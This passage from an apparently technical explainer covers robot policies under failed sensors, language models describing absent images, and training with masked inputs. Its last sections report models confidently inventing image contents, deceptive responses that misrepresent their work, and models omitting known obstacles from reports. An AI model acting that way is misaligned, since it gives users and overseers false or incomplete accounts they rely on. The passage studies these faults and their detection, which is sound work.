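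In random environments, no such guarantee is possible in general. Song and colleagues constructed cases in which the student's behaviour differs from the teacher's by an amount that grows with $\delta H$ and doesn't shrink with more memory. The corresponding bound for reinforcement learning improves with $L$, whether or not the environment is deterministic, but the computation grows exponentially with $L$. The student's failure to match the teacher in the constructed cases doesn't by itself show how much reward it loses compared with the best policy for its own observations.

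The experiments used images of three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. In the deterministic simulator, students trained with DAgger earned the most reward on all three and learned faster than policies trained with reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the teacher. Behavioural cloning did about as well on the walker but worse on the other two.

Song and colleagues then added random noise to every motor command of the humanoid and the dog. As the noise grew, reinforcement learning generally pulled ahead of DAgger. Giving the policy more images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help imitation. Both results agree with the theory. Belief contraction, the proposed explanation, has less support because an estimate of it did not predict performance across the robots. The estimate was worst for the dog, yet reinforcement learning came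 closest to the best possible result on that robot.

A student can lose less performance through imitation if its teacher is trained differently. Failing to tell two similar states apart matters less when the teacher acts almost the same way in both. Training a teacher with motor noise encourages this smooth behaviour. Song and colleagues trained teachers with different amounts of noise, then trained students from each teacher at a noise level of 0.2. The best teachers had trained with more noise than their students faced. The improvement was large for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared when the environment was deterministic.

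A deterministic environment is still not enough reason to choose imitation. The tiger stays behind the same door throughout an episode, but a student that never listens remains completely uncertain which door that is. The guarantee applies only when the observations identify the state without the policy having to seek them out, and Song and colleagues leave tasks that require active information gathering to future work.

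## What does a policy do when an observation is missing or false?

A deployed policy depends on its own sensors, and sensors fail. A hand covers a camera, a cable comes loose, or a video feed sticks on one image. The policy keeps acting anyway, because a neural network computes an output from any list of numbers of the right length. A policy that chooses among a few actions typically gives each action $a$ a score $f_a(x)$ for the input $x$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

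$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_a(x)}}{\sum_b e^{f_b(x)}}.$$

The action probabilities add up to 1 for every input $x$, including inputs unlike anything in training, so the policy always selects an action. It stops or asks for help only if doing so is one of its available actions and training has made that action likely for inputs like $x$.

### A blank, a stale reading and "no data"

The policy's response also depends on what the failed sensor outputs. Suppose a gripper is 10 centimetres from a cube, and at each step the policy moves it 20% of the distance a sensor reports. The sensor fails before the first step.

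| Input to the policy | Movement per step | Gripper after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Working sensor, for comparison | 2 cm, then less and less | 0.1 cm short of the cube |
| Blank: the reading is 0 | None | 10 cm short |
| Frozen: the reading stays at 10 | 2 cm every time | 30 cm too far |
| A separate signal for "no data" | Depends on training | Depends on training |

A working sensor also reads 0 when the gripper touches the cube, and 10 at the starting position. Both faults therefore cause aliasing, and a memoryless policy can't respond to them. A separate input that is 1 when the sensor works and 0 when it doesn't removes the aliasing. This helps only if the sensor sometimes failed in training, because otherwise the policy can't have learned what a 0 on that input means.

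An agent that tracks its belief can easily handle a "no data" signal. If the fault is equally likely in every state, the observation probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule, and the new belief is the predicted belief. The robot in the corridor, for example, would keep its predicted probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40 until the door sensor worked again.

A policy's response to a black camera image is harder to predict than its response to a distance reading of 0, because a black image resembles no normal image. A frozen image looks normal, so detecting it requires comparing it with earlier images or with data from other sensors.

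### Black and frozen cameras on a robot arm

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, compared the two faults in π0.5 and GR00T, two large pretrained robot models that turn a written instruction and camera images into arm movements. One camera showed the whole scene and the other sat on the arm's wrist. The researchers blacked out one camera's image, or froze it at the moment of the fault, and left the other camera working. They trained each model once with proprioception and once without. The table gives the success rates with proprioception on ten simulated tasks, with 150 attempts per condition.

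| Fault | π0.5, from the start | π0.5, after the gripper closes | GR00T, from the start | GR00T, after the gripper closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 66.0% | 44.7% | 72.7% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 77.3% | 8.0% | 58.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% | 26.0% |

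When the fault was present from the start of an attempt, a frozen image reduced performance more than a black one, and losing the wrist camera generally reduced it more than losing the scene camera. Over a larger set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when the scene camera's image was black and 13.1% when the wrist camera's image was black.

After the gripper had closed, the worst fault was a frozen scene camera. This is probably because the wrist camera, the gripper and the object then move together, so an old wrist image stays roughly correct, whereas an old scene image shows the arm where it no longer is.

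The two faults also affected the arm's movements differently. A black image could change the direction of movement at once, and it made the gripper switch between opening and closing more often. With a frozen wrist image, the arm at first moved in almost the same direction as normal. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.99 or higher over the first 20 steps (one second), where 1 means the same direction. By steps 50 to 79 it was close to 0, which means the directions were unrelated.

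For π0.5, freezing the wrist image from the start led to much rougher contact than blacking it out. The arm pushed other objects more than 2 centimetres in 42.7% of episodes with the frozen image, compared with 5.3% with the black one. It kept up a contact force above 100 newtons for at least five steps in 36% of episodes with the frozen image and in none with the black one. GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 82.0% of episodes with the frozen image and 3.3% with the black one. This may be because the policy, like the gripper with the stuck distance reading, keeps commanding the same movement when the image never shows any progress.

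Both policies dropped the object more often when the wrist camera's image went black after the gripper had closed than when it froze. π0.5 dropped it in 4.0% of episodes with a black image and 2.0% with a frozen one, and GR00T in 6.7% and 4.0%. The differences were only three or four episodes out of 150. But without proprioception, the drop rates after a blackout rose to 28.7% for π0.5 and 42.7% for GR00T, increases far too large to be chance.

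Suh and colleagues repeated some of the tests with π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded in all ten trials with both cameras working, nine with the scene camera black, five with it frozen, and none with the wrist camera black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with the scene camera black, the arm touched something other than the block, which never happened with both cameras working. The simulated arm had come closer to its joint limits when images were frozen, but the real arm did not do so consistently.

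### What proprioception can replace

Proprioception in these models consisted of eight numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and two for its fingers. When the scene camera failed on the real arm, π0.5 could still succeed with proprioception, but the version without it failed all ten trials with a black scene image and all ten with a frozen one. Zhao and colleagues' pen-placing arm did better at new table heights without proprioception, but a robot that lacks it has less information to use when a camera fails.

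Suh and colleagues erased parts of the simulated image from one camera at a time to find out what the eight numbers replaced. Whatever they erased remained in the simulation and could still collide with things.

| Erased from the image | Model | Success without proprioception | Success with proprioception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and palm of the gripper, from the scene view | π0.5 | 18.7% | 63.3% |
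| Objects, from the wrist view | π0.5 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Objects, from the wrist view | GR00T | 0% | 0% |

Proprioception, the robot's readings of its own body, can replace an image of the robot, but it gives almost no information about an object the robot hasn't touched. It still helped somewhat when the objects were missing from the wrist view. π0.5 completed no more tasks with proprioception than without it, but it touched things it shouldn't have in 9.5% of steps instead of 12.6%.

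The scene camera still showed every object in the last two rows, so missing information can't fully explain those failures. The policies had learned to rely on the wrist camera for the final approach and did not switch to the scene view. They also used different parts of the robot in each image. π0.5 still succeeded 75.3% of the time when the palm was the only part of the robot visible in the scene view, but only 25.3% of the time when the fingers were missing from the wrist view.

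### Answering questions about absent images

A language-model agent observes the text, images and tool results in its context. If an image fails to upload, the context usually contains no image, rather than a black one. The agent therefore has the information it needs to notice the problem, and it can reply that it can't see an image.

When an image is missing, models often describe it anyway. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of late 2025 on 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, with no image attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind benchmarks commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When asked repeatedly about absent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases, including melanoma and a type of heart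 attack that needs immediate treatment, more often than normal results.

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six standard benchmarks. The four models they tested kept 70% to 80% of their normal scores on average. The figures below for GPT-5.1 on three of the benchmarks come from the published counts of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Without images | With images | Share of score kept | Share kept above guessing |
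|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |

The last column subtracts the score from random guessing before dividing. Even with this correction, GPT-5.1 kept about half of its score.

Asadi and colleagues also state that in every case the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them, but their counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA don't quite support this. The model answered 32.1% of the questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 percentage points.

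### Which explanations have been tested?

One explanation is that the text of the questions often reveals the answer. Asadi and colleagues tested this by training a small text-only model on a large set of chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it scored higher than all the leading image-capable models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording must have contained enough clues for a high score, as the position of the wall did in CoinRun.

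Models may still use images when they have them. Scores rose when the images were present, and Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim models never use images.

Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a guess. On MMMU-Pro, this prompt lowered the score in 23 of 30 subjects and raised it in five. Neither prompt included the image, so the difference came from how the model responded. They suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions more fully when it behaves as if an image exists. They did not test this, and the request to guess may instead have made the model more cautious. In either case, researchers who ask a model to guess in order to find flawed questions will miss some.

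In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open models for signs of the same behaviour when an image was present. An answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so they compared each answer with the model's answer to the same question without the image. They labelled the original answer a mirage if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and grounded if the model said it couldn't answer without the image.

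They then reworded questions slightly until the same image and nearly the same question gave one answer of each kind. A linear classifier learned from the network's internal activity to tell the two kinds apart. On radiology questions, it was right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the answers reached 62% and 59%. On two other benchmarks, the classifiers that used internal activity were right only 57% to 68% of the time.

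Accuracy rose as high as 97% when the classifier received the change in internal activity caused by adding the image. But the labels also came from comparing answers with and without the image, so this higher figure is weaker evidence about what happens while an image is present.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a false image and answers from that. To measure how much the text helps, they compared the probability of the correct answer $a^*$ given the question $Q$ with its probability given an empty prompt $Q_\emptyset$:

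$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset).$$

For one of the models, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question alone made the right answer more likely. On the radiology questions it was −0.41, so the question alone made the right answer slightly less likely, yet mirages were still common. This fits the idea of a false image, but a model could also guess the answer to a yes-or-no question without any internal image. The researchers call their account a hypothesis, and they did not alter the internal activity to see whether the answers changed.

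Another explanation is that training rewards an answer more than an admission that the image is missing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs $c$ and an admission earns 0. If the model's answer is correct with probability $p$, answering earns more on average whenever

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, answering has a positive expected reward whenever the probability $p$ of being correct is above zero. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, the expected reward is positive only when $p$ is above 0.5. GPT-5.1 answers 44% of microscopy questions correctly without images, so it would do better to answer under the first rule and to report the missing image under the second.

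The arithmetic shows why such a reward would encourage answering, but not that it caused the behaviour in these models. Asadi and colleagues hypothesise that models learn to ignore images because text is often the shortest route to a correct answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues also only suggest that reinforcement learning leads models to exploit the reward in this way. Neither study tested the cause directly by training the same model with different rewards for admitting that an image is missing.

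### Removing a sensor as a test

Asadi and colleagues recommend that researchers run every evaluation of an image-capable model both with and without images, and report the difference in scores. If the score barely changes, either the model doesn't use the images or the test doesn't require them. Hiding the opponent in Pong was the same kind of test, and it revealed a dependence on the opponent that importance maps had not shown.

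A large drop in performance is harder to interpret because it depends on what replaces the sensor's input. Suh and colleagues' results for π0.5 without a working scene camera range from almost complete failure to normal performance.

| What happened to the scene camera's input | Success |
|---|---|
| Frozen image | 2.7% |
| Black image | 23.3% |
| Black image, replaced inside the network by an average of normal images | 64.7% |
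| Black image, with a policy that had trained with blackouts | 94.7% |

The last two figures come from separate experiments, in which the unmodified policy scored 22% to 23% with a black image. In all four cases, the policy had no up-to-date information from the scene camera. The last row shows that the other inputs were enough for a policy that had learned to use them, whereas a test with black images alone would have suggested that π0.5 can't do these tasks without that camera.

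The method in the third row needed no retraining. The researchers averaged the network's internal codes for the camera over many normal training images and used this average in place of the black image's code. The average doesn't depend on the current scene, so the improvement must come from removing the misleading effect of the black image. But the same method lowered GR00T's success with a black scene camera, and with π0.5 it doubled the share of episodes in which the arm pushed other objects, from 6.7% to 13.3%.

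Asadi and colleagues use the removal test to filter question-answering benchmarks, discarding every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. With three models, this left 23% to 26% of the questions on each benchmark and changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks.

The filter also discards questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, it would remove $1 - 0.8^3 = 49\%$ of the questions even if the text gave no clues. The remaining questions tend to be ones whose text points to a wrong answer. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered microscopy questions, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

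A deployed system can run a similar check on each answer by generating one response with the image and one without, then comparing them. Asadi and colleagues report that a system for heart images with checks of this kind stopped describing missing images and was as accurate as before.

### Masking inputs during training

An engineer who expects a sensor to fail can simulate the failure during training. Suh and colleagues retrained π0.5 with one camera's image blacked out in 20% of the training samples, which produced the 94.7% success rate in the table. The retrained policy also gave more weight to the working camera. Forcing the original policy to weight its inputs in the same way raised its success rate only from 22.0% to 26.7%, so the retrained policy had learned more than how to weight its inputs.

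Training with black images also helped with frozen ones, raising success from 2.7% to 53.0% with the scene camera frozen and from 0% to 30.0% with the wrist camera frozen. The effect on safety was mixed. In a version without proprioception and with the wrist camera frozen, the training reduced the share of steps in which joints exceeded their speed limits from 2.93% to 0.39%, but increased the share with unwanted contact from 5.91% to 9.98%. A frozen image doesn't look like a fault, so a robot may also need a separate check that the image agrees with its joint readings. Suh and colleagues cite ActFovea, a method that makes this comparison and can trigger a safe stop.

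Masking can improve a policy even if its sensors never fail. Islam and Huber (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, used it to train models that predict how simulated robots will move. A planner then tried out sequences of actions in the model and chose the best. At each training step, the researchers hid a random part of the image and gave the network

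$$\tilde{o} = (G \odot o,\; G),$$

where $o$ is the image and $G$ is a grid with 1 for each visible pixel and 0 for each hidden one. The symbol $\odot$ means that each pixel is multiplied by its value in the grid. A hidden pixel and a visible black pixel both become 0 in the first part, but the second part tells them apart, so it is an explicit "no data" signal.

Islam and Huber argue that a model with a full view can work out the state from the current image, so it has little need to learn how the state changes. If half the image is missing, it has to predict from the previous state and action. Over five training runs per task, masking half the image led to higher returns on three of four tasks. It made no difference on the fourth, a balancing task in which the pole sometimes leaves the camera's view anyway.

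The share of visible pixels varied from step to step. Showing half the pixels on average worked better than showing one fifth or four fifths, while the size of the hidden patches hardly mattered. Every test used complete images, so the results support masking as a way to learn better predictions but don't show that the policy can cope with a broken camera.

### Rewarding an admission

Masking teaches a policy to carry on without an input. If the task is impossible without that input, as with a question about a missing chart, the policy should say so. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training that rewarded the reasoning version of GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't complete a task. The tasks included answering questions about images that had been removed, searching with tools that returned error codes, and doing programming jobs that needed hardware or network access the model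 didn't have.

OpenAI then compared how often the model and the earlier model o3 gave deceptive responses, meaning ones that misrepresented the model's reasoning or what it had done.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Web searches with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Programming tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

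These are large improvements, but the two models differ in many ways besides this reward, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. The tests also closely resembled the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a separate set of questions with no proper answer, the share that the model correctly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%. GPT-5 was also among the models that described absent images in Asadi and colleagues' study. That study used different questions and settings, but the low rate on charts doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere.

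A model can also detect a problem and leave it out of its report. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. For example, if an agent can't find a file and finishes the job without saying so, the user may assume the result takes the file into account. The models had already detected these obstacles, so better sensors or tool messages would not have prevented the omissions. To catch them, a developer has to compare the agent's report with the record of what its tools returned.
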